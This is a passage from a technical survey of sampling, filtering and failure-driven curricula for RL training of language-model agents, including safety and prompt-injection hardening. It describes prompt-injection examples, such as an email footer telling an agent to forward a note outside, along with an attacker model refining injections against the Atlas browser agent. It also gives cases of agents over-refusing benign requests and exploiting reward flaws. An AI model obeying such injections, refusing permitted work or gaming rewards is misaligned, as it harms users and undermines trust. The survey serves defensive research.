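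Li and colleagues compared results after the same number of updates rather than episodes, so the staged filter may have needed many more attempts than plain GRPO. They also tracked 1,495 problems through an ordinary GRPO run. Of the 270 that began in the medium band, only 56 were there at the end. Some of this movement is sampling noise, since each pass rate came from 32 attempts, but a stored list of medium problems can still go out of date quickly.

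### A safety classifier that ran out of mixed groups

*Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) used DAPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to describe what a user wants and then label the prompt harmful or safe. This task is much simpler than running an agent, because the model reads a single prompt and uses no tools.

Their full reward multiplies four scores, for output format, label, description length and description accuracy, so a wrong label makes the whole reward zero. In their GRPO runs, each batch had 16 attempts at each of 128 prompts. With DAPO, the filter repeatedly rejected entire batches as uninformative. The trainer generated replacements until it reached its generation limit, and training ended early.

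The filter interrupted the training, but there is little sign that it harmed the resulting classifier. With DAPO, the classifier's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.824 across five safety tests. GRPO scored 0.836 (95% confidence interval 0.824 to 0.847) with the full reward and 0.818 (0.807 to 0.830) when the reward checked only the format and label, so the DAPO result isn't clearly different from either.

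Ferrao and colleagues attribute this to the all-or-nothing parts of the reward, which gave many attempts a score of zero. The task probably contributes too. A long calculation can go wrong in one attempt and right in the next, which produces mixed groups. Whether a prompt looks harmful depends more on how the model interprets it, and the model may interpret it the same way in all 16 attempts, which would put many pass rates close to 0 or 1.

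Suppose every prompt had a pass rate of either 0.01 or 0.99. Only 15% of groups of 16 attempts would contain both passes and failures, so filling one batch of 128 would take about 860 prompts and 13,800 attempts. The dataset had only 1,275 prompts. Ferrao and colleagues also deliberately chose borderline prompts, on which people often disagree. If the model consistently disagrees with the human label, all 16 attempts fail.

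An agent's episodes may vary more, because an early tool call can change the rest of the episode. But the sandbox reward of Sha and colleagues also falls to zero after one failed check, so an agent trained with it could have the same problem. A developer can limit this problem by capping the number of replacement prompts and then updating on the mixed groups already found.

The filter should also use the same reward as the update. Sixteen responses can all have the correct label but earn different rewards if some describe the user's intent better than others. A filter that checks only the labels would discard that group, even though GRPO could use the differences in reward to improve the model.

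### Rare failures in a nearly mastered category

Dropping problems that a model already solves 99% of the time does little harm in mathematics training, but when an agent can transfer money, the 1% of attempts that fail may be the most important part of the data.

Suppose the agent's pass rate in category A rises to 0.99. About 8% of groups of eight then contain a failure, usually just one. DAPO's filter keeps these groups, and GRPO gives a single failed attempt an advantage of about −2.6. The band from 0.2 to 0.8 discards groups with a single failure, because their pass rate is 0.875. It would discard 97% of the groups in which the agent failed at least once, and 83% even at A's original pass rate of 0.95. The agent would learn nothing from the failures in those groups, although the trainer had run the episodes and the judge had caught the failures.

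A developer could avoid this by removing the upper limit and dropping only unanimous groups and those with very few passes. The poor results for skewed bands don't rule out this approach, because every skewed band Bae and colleagues tried also kept one kind of unanimous group.

Another option is to make more attempts. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that filtering with a fixed group size pushes training towards medium difficulty, because all the attempts in a group often have the same outcome on very easy or very hard prompts. It adapts the sampling so that the model can still learn from prompts with low pass rates. The same idea would work for rare failures, but at a pass rate of 0.99 it takes 100 attempts on average to see the first failure.

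*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) instead increases the advantage of rare correct answers on difficult prompts, a change that adds fewer than 30 lines of code to DAPO. A safety developer might conversely want to give extra weight to rare failures in categories the model has mastered. Either change would also magnify the judge's mistakes, because a single wrong verdict in an otherwise unanimous group looks like a rare pass or failure.

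SPO doesn't need a mixed group. If v̂ is 0.99 and the attempt fails, its advantage before normalisation is −0.99, so the update can use the failure immediately. But SPO draws such a prompt only about a quarter as often as one with a pass rate of one half, so training includes fewer of these failures.

Filtering after generation makes it easier to detect a decline in a mastered category, because the trainer keeps running that category at its usual rate and even the discarded groups show whether the agent still passes. If A's pass rate fell to 0.80, the drop would show up quickly, and half of A's groups would fall inside the band from 0.2 to 0.8. Under the Kimi rule, a scenario with a pass rate of 0.99 would be drawn about one ninetieth as often as one at 0.10, so a similar decline could go unnoticed for much longer.

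## Weighting the worst task in Multi-Task GRPO

Pass-rate filters pick prompts the model can learn from, but they don't deliberately give more practice to categories the model is bad at. *Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method, MT-GRPO, that shifts training towards the tasks with the lowest rewards. One of its experiments compares MT-GRPO with a version that gives every task an equal share of training throughout. This is probably the closest existing test of whether favouring weak categories beats a fixed mixture in language-model training, although the paper's main experiments use the same three kinds of puzzle as the work on Self-Evolving Curriculum (SEC).

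### Limiting the gap between tasks

Training on several tasks usually maximises the average reward. MT-GRPO starts from an objective that also limits the gaps between tasks. If Jₖ is the expected reward on task k, the aim is to maximise

(1/K) Σₖ Jₖ, subject to |Jₖ − Jⱼ| ≤ ε for every pair of tasks.

Taken literally, the constraint has an odd consequence. If one task is stuck at zero, the model can only satisfy it by getting worse at the others. Ramesh and colleagues avoid this by replacing the constraint with a penalty and never giving a task negative weight. The model then plays against an adversary. The model tries to maximise the expression below, and the adversary chooses task weights zₖ, which add up to 1, to minimise it:

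Σₖ zₖJₖ + (ε/2) Σₖ |zₖ − 1/K|

The second term is the relaxation term, which makes uneven weights costly for the adversary. (The paper's main text prints it with a minus sign, which would reward uneven weights, but the derivation in the appendix gives a plus.)

For a fixed model, each unit of weight moved from task k to the worst task lowers the first sum by the gap between their rewards and raises the penalty by ε. The adversary therefore moves all the weight from every task that is more than ε ahead of the worst one to the worst task, and leaves the others at 1/K. If ε is zero, the worst task gets all the weight. With categories A, B and C of the running example, whose pass rates are 0.95, 0.50 and 0.10, setting ε to 0.5 would give C two thirds of the weight, B one third and A nothing. So even under the relaxed objective, training can stop practising a category that the agent has nearly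 mastered.

### Rewards as the failure signal

MT-GRPO doesn't compute these weights exactly. It keeps a number ξₖ for each task, turns the numbers into weights with a softmax, and adjusts them after every update. In the strict version, where ε is zero, the adjustment is

ξₖ ← ξₖ − βzₖ(Jₖ − J̄)

where J̄ is the weighted average reward and β is a step size. Suppose three tasks have equal weights and rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3. The average is 0.57, so the first task loses weight and the other two gain some, the third most of all.

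Older methods of this type, known as distributionally robust optimisation, raise the weight of whichever group of examples has the highest training loss. This doesn't work with the GRPO loss, because GRPO's advantages add up to zero in every group of responses. Just before an update, the loss is therefore zero at any pass rate, apart from any penalty for moving away from a reference model, so a task the model always fails has the same loss as one it always solves. Ramesh and colleagues use the tasks' actual rewards instead.

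*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies a similar adversary to groups of prompts sorted by difficulty. The method computes a "loss-like" score for each response, averages the scores over a prompt's attempts, and uses the averages in each group to set the weights. For this purpose, the score has to stay high on prompts the model always fails.

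A developer who bases the weights on rewards should average the rewards over all the agent's attempts, including those in groups that a filter later drops. With eight attempts per scenario, a category with a pass rate of 0.01 averages 0.13 in its mixed groups (those with both passes and failures), and one with a pass rate of 0.95 averages 0.85. Weights based only on the mixed groups would understate the difference between the categories.

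### Collapse onto one task

Ramesh and colleagues tried the strict version on Countdown, Zebra and ARC puzzles. Nearly all the weight went to whichever type of puzzle was currently worst, and after the early steps Countdown got almost none. Both the worst-task score and the average were low.

The method for updating the weights probably makes the collapse faster. Multi-Task GRPO passes the updates through AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each one, with a learning rate of 0.025. If a task stays below the average, its ξ rises by roughly 0.025 per step whether the gap is large or small. If the other tasks' values fall at the same rate, the ratio of its weight to theirs grows by a factor of about 150 in 100 steps, and a full run lasts 720 steps.

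A model trained this way sees almost only one task at a time, so it may forget the others. In a separate experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained on each family of puzzles in turn for 240 steps, and accuracy on earlier families fell once training moved on.

In the objective, a positive ε counteracts the collapse. The algorithm has no ε, however, and relies on a measure of improvement. It replaces Jₖ in the weight adjustment with

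sₖ = Iₖ + λJₖ

where Iₖ is the change in the task's GRPO objective over the latest update. If two tasks are equally weak, the one that has stopped improving gets more weight. A large λ brings the method close to strict worst-task weighting, while a small one favours balanced improvement, so λ works in the opposite direction to ε.

Multi-Task GRPO uses improvement in the opposite way to a learning-progress sampler, which gives more practice to tasks whose scores are changing. The better approach depends on why a task has stalled. More practice helps if the model has seen too few useful examples, but it is wasted if the task can't be learned. The improvement term doesn't distinguish these cases. If the model fails every attempt at a task, the measured improvement is zero, so the task counts as both weak and stalled.

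Ramesh and colleagues also tested a simpler remedy that uses only rewards but keeps pulling every ξ back towards zero, which makes the weights more equal. With three puzzles, a strong pull gave about the same worst-task accuracy as the improvement term and a higher average, though accuracy on ARC was lower. With nine tasks, the same pull gave lower worst-task accuracy than DAPO. A pull twenty times weaker beat the baselines on the worst task but did not beat MT-GRPO with a large λ. The improvement term isn't the only way to prevent collapse, and both remedies need tuning.

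### Half the draw but 7% of the useful groups

Even well-chosen weights may not determine what the model learns from. Suppose two categories each supply half of the sampled scenarios, and the agent attempts each scenario eight times. It passes 1% of episodes in the weak category and 50% in the other. Out of 100 scenarios from each category, about 8 in the weak category produce a group with both passes and failures, compared with 99 in the other. The weak category therefore supplies only about 7% of the groups the model can learn from.

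DAPO's filter doesn't correct this, because it refills the batch from the same draw.

When Ramesh and colleagues used adaptive weights without correcting for this gap, ARC had an average weight of about 0.80 but made up only about 0.45 of the batch after filtering. These figures imply that an ARC prompt was roughly a fifth as likely to pass the filter as a prompt from the other two puzzles. The model made 72 attempts at each prompt, which should produce far fewer unanimous groups than eight attempts would, so the gap could be larger for an agent trained with groups of eight.

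Their ratio-preserving sampler sets the shares after filtering instead of before:

1. Use the task weights to draw a target number of mixed groups for each task.
2. Estimate how often each task's groups are unanimous, and draw more prompts from tasks where this happens often, up to five times as many.
3. Generate attempts for three times as many prompts as the batch needs, and drop the unanimous groups.
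4. Generate more for any task that is still short of its target, until every target is met or a limit on the number of rounds is reached.

This can take many episodes. In the two-category example, filling a batch with 16 mixed groups from each category takes about 207 scenarios from the weak category and 16 from the other, or nearly 1,800 episodes. Refilling the batch by drawing evenly from both categories takes about 480 episodes but gives the weak category only two or three places in the batch.

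A weighting rule based on rewards can partly compensate for the lack of this sampler, because a task that gets too little useful practice stays weak and gains weight. When Ramesh and colleagues removed the ratio rule from MT-GRPO but kept the filtering and resampling, ARC's average weight rose from 0.43 to 0.63. Its share of the batch still fell from 0.43 to 0.36, and its accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.4%.

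### Adaptive weights against equal shares

The first experiment used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and the medium-difficulty version of each puzzle. The baselines were GRPO, DAPO, and both of these combined with SEC. Taking MT-GRPO apart gives the most useful comparison:

| Method | How it sets the shares | Worst task | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Equal draw | 30.3% | 52.0% |
| GRPO with adaptive weights | Adaptive draw | 41.9% | 43.9% |
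| DAPO | Equal draw, unanimous groups dropped | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| Ratio-preserving sampler alone | Equal after filtering | 54.6% | 68.9% |
| MT-GRPO, λ = 0.25 | Adaptive after filtering | 58.8% | Higher than DAPO |

Adaptive weights alone raised the worst score by 11.6 percentage points but lowered the average by 8.1. Much of the apparent balance came from lower scores on the two better puzzles, which averaged about 63% under plain GRPO and about 45% with adaptive weights.

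MT-GRPO beat plain GRPO by 28.5 points on the worst task, but most of that gain didn't require adaptive weights. DAPO, which sampled tasks equally, beat GRPO by 22.3 points. Keeping each task's share equal after filtering added 2 points, and adapting the shares added the remaining 4.2. Ramesh and colleagues call MT-GRPO's average accuracy competitive but don't claim that it beats the equal-share version.

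The 4.2-point gain is the best estimate here of what adaptive weighting adds to a fixed mixture, but it is uncertain. Each task has 200 test questions, so if the model answers each question once, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 5 points. Ramesh and colleagues don't say how many seeds they ran. They also report two worst-task accuracies for plain GRPO after all 720 steps, 30.3% in the comparison above and 34.5% in the timing results below, a difference as large as the gain.

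The evidence on speed looks stronger:

| Method | Worst task after 80 hours | Average after 80 hours | Hours until worst task reached 40% | Hours until worst task reached 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 34.5% | 53.7% | Not reached | Not reached |
| DAPO | 43.2% | 59.4% | 49.2 | 98.0 |
| MT-GRPO, λ = 0.2 | 53.6% | 60.6% | 17.6 | 38.6 |

Ramesh and colleagues also report that MT-GRPO reached 50% on the worst task in half as many training steps as the baselines. Each of its steps took about 10% longer than DAPO's, mostly because of the extra sampling. The times in hours include this extra work. But these results don't include the equal-share version of the sampler, so it's unclear how much of the speedup came from adapting the weights.

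In the second experiment, the same model trained on easy, medium and hard versions of all three puzzles, with eight attempts per prompt. The worst-task score reached 46.3% with λ = 1.2, about 16 points above GRPO and 6 above DAPO. Average accuracy fell as λ rose. A large λ concentrated the gains on the hard Zebra puzzles, the weakest of the nine tasks. With a small λ, the model outperformed DAPO on the hard tasks in general but did worse on the easy ones.

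The filter in this experiment also kept groups whose rewards differed only in partial credit for format, so a weak task could meet its target partly with groups from which the model learned nothing about solving the puzzle. Such differences in format credit can also distort SEC's payoff.

MT-GRPO's largest gain over DAPO was on a more varied mixture of mathematics, ARC, chemistry and physics. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 37.6% on its worst task with λ = 0.2 and 33.1% with λ = 0.05, compared with 25.0% for DAPO and 15.0% for GRPO. The higher λ again reduced average accuracy somewhat. Across four scientific subjects, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model scored 45.8% on its worst subject with MT-GRPO, higher than with any baseline. Several baselines peaked and then got worse, so Ramesh and colleagues compared each method at its best point in training.

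### Puzzles and risk categories

The filtering problem should also occur in safety training, because it depends only on pass rates and group size. If an agent almost always fails to ask before deleting files, drawing half the scenarios from that category won't give it half the influence on training.

The argument for favoring the worst-scoring task applies less well to safety scenarios. Ramesh and colleagues assume that every question has a correct answer a program can verify, and performance on all three of their puzzles improved with training. In the running example, the worst category is D, where the judge fails every episode. Strict weighting would give D all the weight, and the relaxed objective with ε = 0.3 would give D 80% and C 20%. C, the weakest category the agent could improve on, would therefore get no more weight than under an even mixture.

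The ratio-preserving sampler would make this worse. Once the other categories had met their targets, it would keep generating episodes for D, which can never produce a mixed group. With a batch of 32 scenarios and eight attempts at each, every extra round would run 768 episodes. Ten rounds, the limit in the first puzzle experiment, would waste 7,680 episodes in a single update. Two rounds, the limit in the second experiment, would waste 1,536, six times as many as a normal update uses. A developer could stop resampling a category after several rounds without a mixed group and have someone inspect its scenarios and judge.

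Removing D would leave E, where the judge passes or fails episodes at random with equal probability. E wouldn't get much weight at first, but once A, B and C had all risen above 0.50, it would have the lowest reward and training would shift towards it. Nearly all its groups would be mixed, so the sampler could easily fill its share. A judge that passes unsafe episodes causes the opposite error. The category looks strong and loses weight, so the agent gets less practice where it may need more.

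Comparing pass rates across risk categories also assumes that a failure matters equally in each. Failing 5% of money-transfer scenarios may be more dangerous than failing 40% of scenarios about minor privacy leaks. A developer could set a target for each category and use the shortfall from that target in place of the raw reward.

Worst-task weighting may have an advantage in safety training that the puzzle experiments don't test. If legitimate requests are a separate category and the agent is rewarded for completing them, over-refusal lowers that category's score and so increases its weight before the agent becomes useless. With a fixed mixture, the developer would have to notice the problem and change the shares by hand.

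## Turning an agent's failed trajectories into new training tasks

A sampler can only draw scenarios that someone has already written. If few scenarios in the pool test a particular mistake, giving them more weight makes the agent repeat the same few, and the agent may memorise the right answers without learning the general rule. In 2026 several groups instead created new training material from the agent's failed trajectories, which are full records of episodes, including messages, tool calls and tool results.

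*SENTINEL* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used a program to write new tasks aimed at the mistakes an agent was making. The agent handles customer service for an online shop, so the work isn't specifically about safety, but a safety developer would care about some of the mistakes.

### One mistake in SENTINEL's loop

SENTINEL has three parts. The Solver is the agent in training, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The Controller looks for patterns in the Solver's failures, and the Proposer writes tasks that target those patterns. The agent works in the retail part of Tau2-Bench, a test in which it cancels orders, exchanges products and processes returns for simulated customers. The shop's policy sometimes requires the agent to ask for confirmation before it acts, as in category C of the running example. If the agent skips this step, the loop should respond as follows:

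1. The Solver attempts 16 tasks per batch, eight times each. In some episodes, it changes an order without asking the customer to confirm.
2. After every 12 batches, or about 1,500 episodes, the Controller collects episodes with a reward below 0.5 and removes duplicates. It also samples successful episodes, so that the Proposer can avoid skills the agent already has.
3. A language model compares the agent's tool calls with the correct ones and lists recurring mistakes, with a count and a probable cause for each. One entry might be that the agent acts before the customer has confirmed.
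4. The Controller compares this list with those from earlier rounds. A mistake that keeps returning gets high priority, and one that has disappeared gets low priority.
5. The Proposer writes at most ten new tasks. To target missing confirmations, it writes requests that need further clarification when the agent asks the customer to confirm.
6. The new tasks join the original ones in the pool, and the Solver trains on both with GRPO. A filter drops unanimous groups.

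Wang and colleagues describe a way to ensure that each new task has a solution. The Proposer first explores the shop's database and makes a sequence of tool calls that achieves a plausible goal. It then writes a customer request whose solution is that sequence. This would prevent the unsolvable scenarios that skewed failure-proportional sampling in robot navigation. But the prompt in their appendix is for writing a new customer story that leads to the correct actions from a task the agent has already failed, so the new task is a variation on an old one.

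The reward may also fail to penalize the mistake in this example. An episode passes if the database ends in the right state and the agent has given the customer the required information. The trainer subtracts 0.5 if the agent skips the identity check, and smaller amounts for malformed calls, repeated calls and long outputs. Wang and colleagues describe no separate check for confirmation, so an agent that cancels the right order without asking could apparently earn the full reward. The Controller would then detect the missing confirmation only in episodes that failed for another reason.

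A task could expose the mistake by having the customer correct the order number when the agent asks for confirmation. An agent that acts before asking would then change the wrong order and fail the database check. Safety developers could similarly write scenarios in which an unsafe shortcut leads to an outcome that a program can detect.

### General tasks and targeted tasks

As a baseline, Wang and colleagues trained the same model on general retail tasks that a language model had written before training began. They also repeated the comparison with a model they had first fine-tuned on 2,872 example trajectories. The table shows how often the agent completed a test task on its first try:

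| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | After general tasks | After SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.4% | 69.0% | 74.9% |
| Fine-tuned on examples | 74.3% | 68.1% | 78.1% |

The test used different customers, orders and products from those in training, so the agent couldn't have memorised the answers. Training also made the agent more consistent. Its chance of completing a task in all three attempts rose from 43.2% for the original model to 47.4% after training on general tasks and 51.2% after training with SENTINEL. An agent that handles other people's orders should probably be judged on this stricter measure, and even after SENTINEL it fails at least one of the three attempts on almost half of the tasks.

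General training made the fine-tuned model worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model can fall into loops of repeated tool calls or exploit flaws in the reward. Fine-tuning alone did almost as well as training the original model with SENTINEL, so a developer with good examples could get much of the gain more simply.

It isn't clear how much of SENTINEL's advantage comes from targeting. SENTINEL also adds new tasks throughout training, which might help regardless of which mistakes they target. The reward deductions may also contribute, because Wang and colleagues don't say whether the general-task runs used them, and one deduction directly discourages repeated tool calls. An experiment could isolate the effect of targeting by having the Proposer write the same number of new tasks about randomly chosen mistakes, under the same reward. The results also have no error bars.

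SENTINEL would add few new tasks, at most 160 over 200 batches. If the original pool had 1,000 tasks and the sampler drew evenly from old and new tasks alike, the new ones would make up at most 14% of the draw by the end. Wang and colleagues don't give the size of the pool or say whether new tasks get priority, so we can't tell how far the training mixture shifted.

The failures changed during training. Early on, the Controller mostly found that the agent had skipped necessary actions, such as calculating a price difference. Once the agent had learned these basics, more policy mistakes appeared, including missing confirmations. A developer who had settled on a list of weaknesses at the start might have overlooked them.

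Wang and colleagues acknowledge that SENTINEL can't target a failure the agent never shows during training, so it may miss rare situations. If an agent makes a dangerous transfer in one episode out of 1,000, there is about a 22% chance that none occurs in the 1,500 episodes between two reviews. Even if one does, the Controller may not respond to it, because it looks for recurring patterns. Wang and colleagues suggest adding a few hand-designed stress tests. A developer can also train a separate attacker to search for failures that ordinary tasks don't provoke.

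### FATE turns failures into repair exercises

*On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (Yin, Li and Wang, 2026) uses failed trajectories to improve agent safety. Its method, FATE, keeps the original scenarios but turns each failure into a new exercise. FATE gives the model the task, its failed attempt and the judge's comments, and the model has to write a corrected attempt.

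The judge gives every attempt four scores between 0 and 1. Security measures whether the agent resisted attacks and harmful requests. Utility measures whether it completed the legitimate task. Over-refusal control is high when the agent doesn't refuse unnecessarily, and trajectory control is high when its tool calls are valid and safe.

In one of their examples, a user asks the agent to find an email and copy a flight's arrival time into a travel note. A footer in the email tells the agent to forward the note to an outside address. The agent prepares to forward it and never updates the note. It scores 0 for security, 0.25 for utility, 1 for over-refusal control and 0.40 for trajectory control. FATE then works as follows:

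1. The same model proposes eight corrected attempts.
2. The trainer resets the environment, carries out each attempt and scores it again.
3. A filter removes attempts that score too low on utility, over-refusal control or trajectory control. For a legitimate task under attack, the minimums are 0.60, 0.70 and 0.70.
4. The trainer removes any attempt that another one beats on at least one score and at least equals on the rest. The attempts that remain form the Pareto front.
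5. A formula picks a balanced attempt from the front. Here, the chosen repair reads the arrival time, updates the note and sends nothing.
6. The model learns to imitate the chosen repairs, then practises writing repairs with a variant of GRPO that uses the same formula as its reward.

The formula is

r = Σₘ wₘzₘ − λ maxₘ wₘ(1 − zₘ)

where zₘ is the score on objective m, wₘ is its weight, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The first term is a weighted average. The second subtracts the largest weighted shortfall, which makes it harder for one excellent score to hide a very bad one.

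In another example, a user asks for a summary of calendar invitations, and the agent refuses because one reminder mentions account security. The refusal scores 0.95 for security but 0.10 for utility and 0 for over-refusal control. A trainer that ranked attempts only by security would rate this one nearly perfect, but it would fail FATE's minimums for ordinary tasks.

But FATE sets no minimum for security. An attempt that follows an attacker's instruction while also completing the user's task could have the highest utility, which would keep it on the Pareto front. The formula would normally favor a safer attempt, but if there were none, the model would learn to imitate the unsafe repair. The minimum for trajectory control probably removes many such attempts, but a minimum for security would be a simple safeguard.

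FATE may be especially useful for categories the agent almost always fails, where GRPO rarely gets a mixed group. A model that can see its mistake and the judge's comments may succeed much more often, and each success gives it an example to imitate. Yin and colleagues don't report repair success by original pass rate, so this is a guess.

### Results by category

Yin and colleagues trained on one set of tasks from two public tests and evaluated on another. AgentDojo covers prompt injection, and AgentHarm covers harmful requests. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model failed before training and after two rounds of FATE:

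| Test | Category | Before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Banking | 87.5% | 59.4% | −28.1 |
| AgentDojo | Email | 84.0% | 56.2% | −27.8 |
| AgentDojo | Calendar | 79.2% | 52.8% | −26.4 |
| AgentDojo | Travel | 78.1% | 51.6% | −26.5 |
| AgentDojo | Workspace | 77.2% | 50.0% | −27.2 |
| AgentHarm | Cybercrime | 78.1% | 15.6% | −62.5 |
| AgentHarm | Fraud | 75.0% | 14.1% | −60.9 |
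| AgentHarm | Physical harm | 73.4% | 12.5% | −60.9 |
| AgentHarm | Harassment | 68.8% | 10.9% | −57.9 |
| AgentHarm | Illicit behaviour | 64.2% | 9.4% | −54.8 |

These are actual risk categories, and every one improved. The weakest category improved most on AgentHarm, but on AgentDojo the gains were nearly equal across categories, and banking remained the weakest, with attacks still succeeding more than half the time. Yin and colleagues give no category results for training without failures, so the table doesn't show whether FATE helped the weak categories more than a fixed mixture would have.

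The agent completed 39.2% of legitimate tasks under attack, up from 13.2%, and 83.6% of benign tasks, up from 74.2%. Unnecessary refusals fell from 10.4% to 8.2%, so the agent didn't become safer simply by refusing more.

The abstract reports that FATE reduced successful attacks by 33.5% and harmful compliance by 82.6% compared with "strong baselines", but both figures match the comparison with the untrained model. Tool Filter, the best competing defence against prompt injection, let through 55.2% of attacks, and FATE let through 54.0%. FATE's lead was much clearer on tasks completed under attack, where Tool Filter reached 31.2%.

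On ATBench, which tests whether a model can recognise unsafe trajectories, the FATE model reached 77.8% accuracy, slightly above the best closed model in the comparison. The untrained Qwen3 model isn't in that comparison, so the result doesn't show how much FATE improved accuracy.

Yin and colleagues also tested other ways to use failures:

| Training | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed under attack | Harmful compliance |
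|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 13.2% | 71.9% |
| Imitate the failed attempts | 83.4% | 10.8% | 75.0% |
| More training without FATE | 78.1% | 15.4% | 67.2% |
| Own repairs, unfiltered | 62.1% | 28.1% | 28.1% |
| Repairs by a stronger model | 56.8% | 34.4% | 17.2% |
| Own repairs, chosen for security alone | 55.2% | 28.6% | 14.1% |
| FATE | 54.0% | 39.2% | 12.5% |

About 70% of the reduction in successful attacks came from training on unfiltered repairs. Choosing repairs by several objectives mainly helped preserve the agent's usefulness. When security was the only criterion, almost the same share of attacks succeeded, but the agent completed 10.6 percentage points fewer tasks. Removing only the over-refusal objective had a similar effect, and the agent completed 30.2% of tasks while 55.8% of attacks succeeded.

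"More training without FATE" is the closest here to a fixed mixture, and it helped very little. But Yin and colleagues describe it in one sentence and don't specify its tasks or rewards, so the result is weak evidence that using failures is better.

The smaller differences are also hard to trust because the results for unfiltered repairs are identical, to three decimal places on all four reported measures, to those for FATE with a quarter of the usual number of judge calls. These should be different experiments, each averaged over three runs.

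### SafeEvolve writes lessons instead of tasks

*SafeEvolve* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) turns failures into written advice but still draws its training tasks from a fixed distribution. The advice consists of a general safety prompt and a bank of short "skills". One skill is to look up a unique identifier when a booking tool rejects a flight number as ambiguous. A language model proposes each edit, and the trainer keeps it only if it improves results on a set of internal tasks without harming safety or usefulness. After ten rounds, five accepted edits had expanded the bank from 26 skills to 47. The agent then learns to use the skills, first by imitating successful episodes and then with GRPO.

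A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model's harmful score on AgentHarm fell from 56.5 to 12.3, and the share of harmful requests it refused rose from 29% to 84%. Its score on benign requests also fell, from 83.1 to 71.3, which is a substantial loss of usefulness. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell from 2.4% to 0.8%, and ordinary task completion rose slightly.

Most of the safety gain didn't require training. Giving the skills to the untrained model lowered its harmful score to 16.8. GRPO on the same task distribution without the skills raised the score to 63.8 and almost halved ordinary task completion on AgentDojo. In SENTINEL's retail experiment, reinforcement learning on general tasks also made the fine-tuned model worse, though it slightly improved the original one. Failure-based methods may therefore look better partly because they are compared with an unstable baseline.

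Mao and colleagues also tried updating the skills during training to keep the advice relevant to the agent's current weaknesses. The harmful score rose from 12.3 with fixed skills to 27.0 with updated ones. The benign score recovered to 83.2, so the updates may partly have traded safety for usefulness. With an older Qwen3 model, however, the harmful score rose from 15.5 to 41.0 and the benign score didn't improve. So more recent failures aren't necessarily better training material, at least when the trainer checks each change on a limited set of tasks.

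### Retrieving old tasks with similar failures

A trainer can also use failures to search the existing task pool. In *Role-Agent* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads each failed trajectory and names the type of mistake. If the agent picks up the wrong apple in a simulated kitchen, for example, the model might label this "entity confusion". It then finds earlier tasks with similar mistakes and returns them to training. Tasks that look quite different can share a type of mistake, so a sampler based on topic or kind of harm could miss the connection.

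The agent used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which also did the labelling. Without this component, the success rate fell from 90.9% to 87.5% on household tasks and from 71.9% to 66.9% on online shopping. The comparison doesn't include a version that replays failed tasks at random, so it can't show whether matching the type of mistake matters.

The household results are reported separately for six types of task, so they are a useful test of whether weak categories catch up. Role-Agent builds on the reinforcement-learning method GiGPO. It outperformed GiGPO by 7.7 to 15.3 percentage points on the three weakest types but by only 0.2 to 2.6 on the three strongest, which were already above 94% and had little room to improve. Wang, Ma and colleagues also rewarded the agent for predicting the results of its actions, which probably accounts for some of the gain.

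### Choosing between old and new scenarios

Suppose category C in the running example has 40 scenarios. Under failure-proportional sampling, it supplies about ten of the 32 scenarios in each batch, so each of its scenarios returns about every four updates. If the agent's pass rates stayed the same, it would have trained on each one about 50 times after 200 updates. It might learn to ask before deleting the files in those 40 scenarios without learning to ask in general. New tasks reduce this risk by changing the details.

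New tasks can also be easier or harder than the originals. SENTINEL prompts for tasks that combine something the agent does well with something it still gets wrong. For an agent that almost never asks for confirmation, a suitable task could produce a few passes in each group of eight, giving GRPO both passes and failures to compare. Resampling existing scenarios can't do this if every scenario in the category is too hard. Samplers that chose among random worlds in Craftax also had this problem.

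Old scenarios already have checks, but a new task needs its own or has to borrow one. If SENTINEL reuses the actions listed as correct for a failed task, as its appendix describes, it also copies any errors in them. A sampler would keep choosing a faulty scenario in category D, where every attempt fails, but SENTINEL could add ten more scenarios with the same fault.

Under FATE, by contrast, none of the eight repairs for D would pass, so the trainer would waste episodes but wouldn't teach the agent anything false. A category in which repairs never succeed would be easy to spot, and the developer could ask someone to inspect its judge. The random judge in E would be harder to notice. If it passed each repair with a probability of one half, at least one of the eight would pass 99.6% of the time, and the agent would learn to imitate a repair chosen by luck.

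## Training browser and tool agents on prompt injections that still succeed

Some developers train a second model, an attacker, to provoke failures that ordinary tasks miss. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company does this for the agent in its Atlas browser, which reads web pages and can click and type for the user. The loop works roughly like this:

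1. An attacker model, itself trained by reinforcement learning, proposes an injection.
2. A simulator runs the agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker revises the injection and tries again, several times if necessary.
3. When the attacker finds a new class of attack that works, OpenAI trains updated agents against its best attacker, "prioritizing the attacks where the target agents currently fail".
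4. OpenAI releases the new agent and continues the search. By December 2025 it had already sent one version trained this way to all Atlas users.

OpenAI doesn't give a sampling rule for the third step, though it sounds like failure-proportional sampling. OpenAI may draw attacks in proportion to how often they succeed, drop those the agent resists, or simply add the new ones to the pool. It also doesn't compare the method with a fixed mixture or report how often attacks succeeded before and after training.

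Sampling by failure may suit prompt injection better than other risks because the scenarios usually have a solution, which is to ignore the injected text and finish the user's task. A developer can run the same task without the injection to check that the agent can complete it and that the judge passes the agent when it does. This check would expose a broken judge like the one in category D.

### GPT-Red and the weaker half of the attacks

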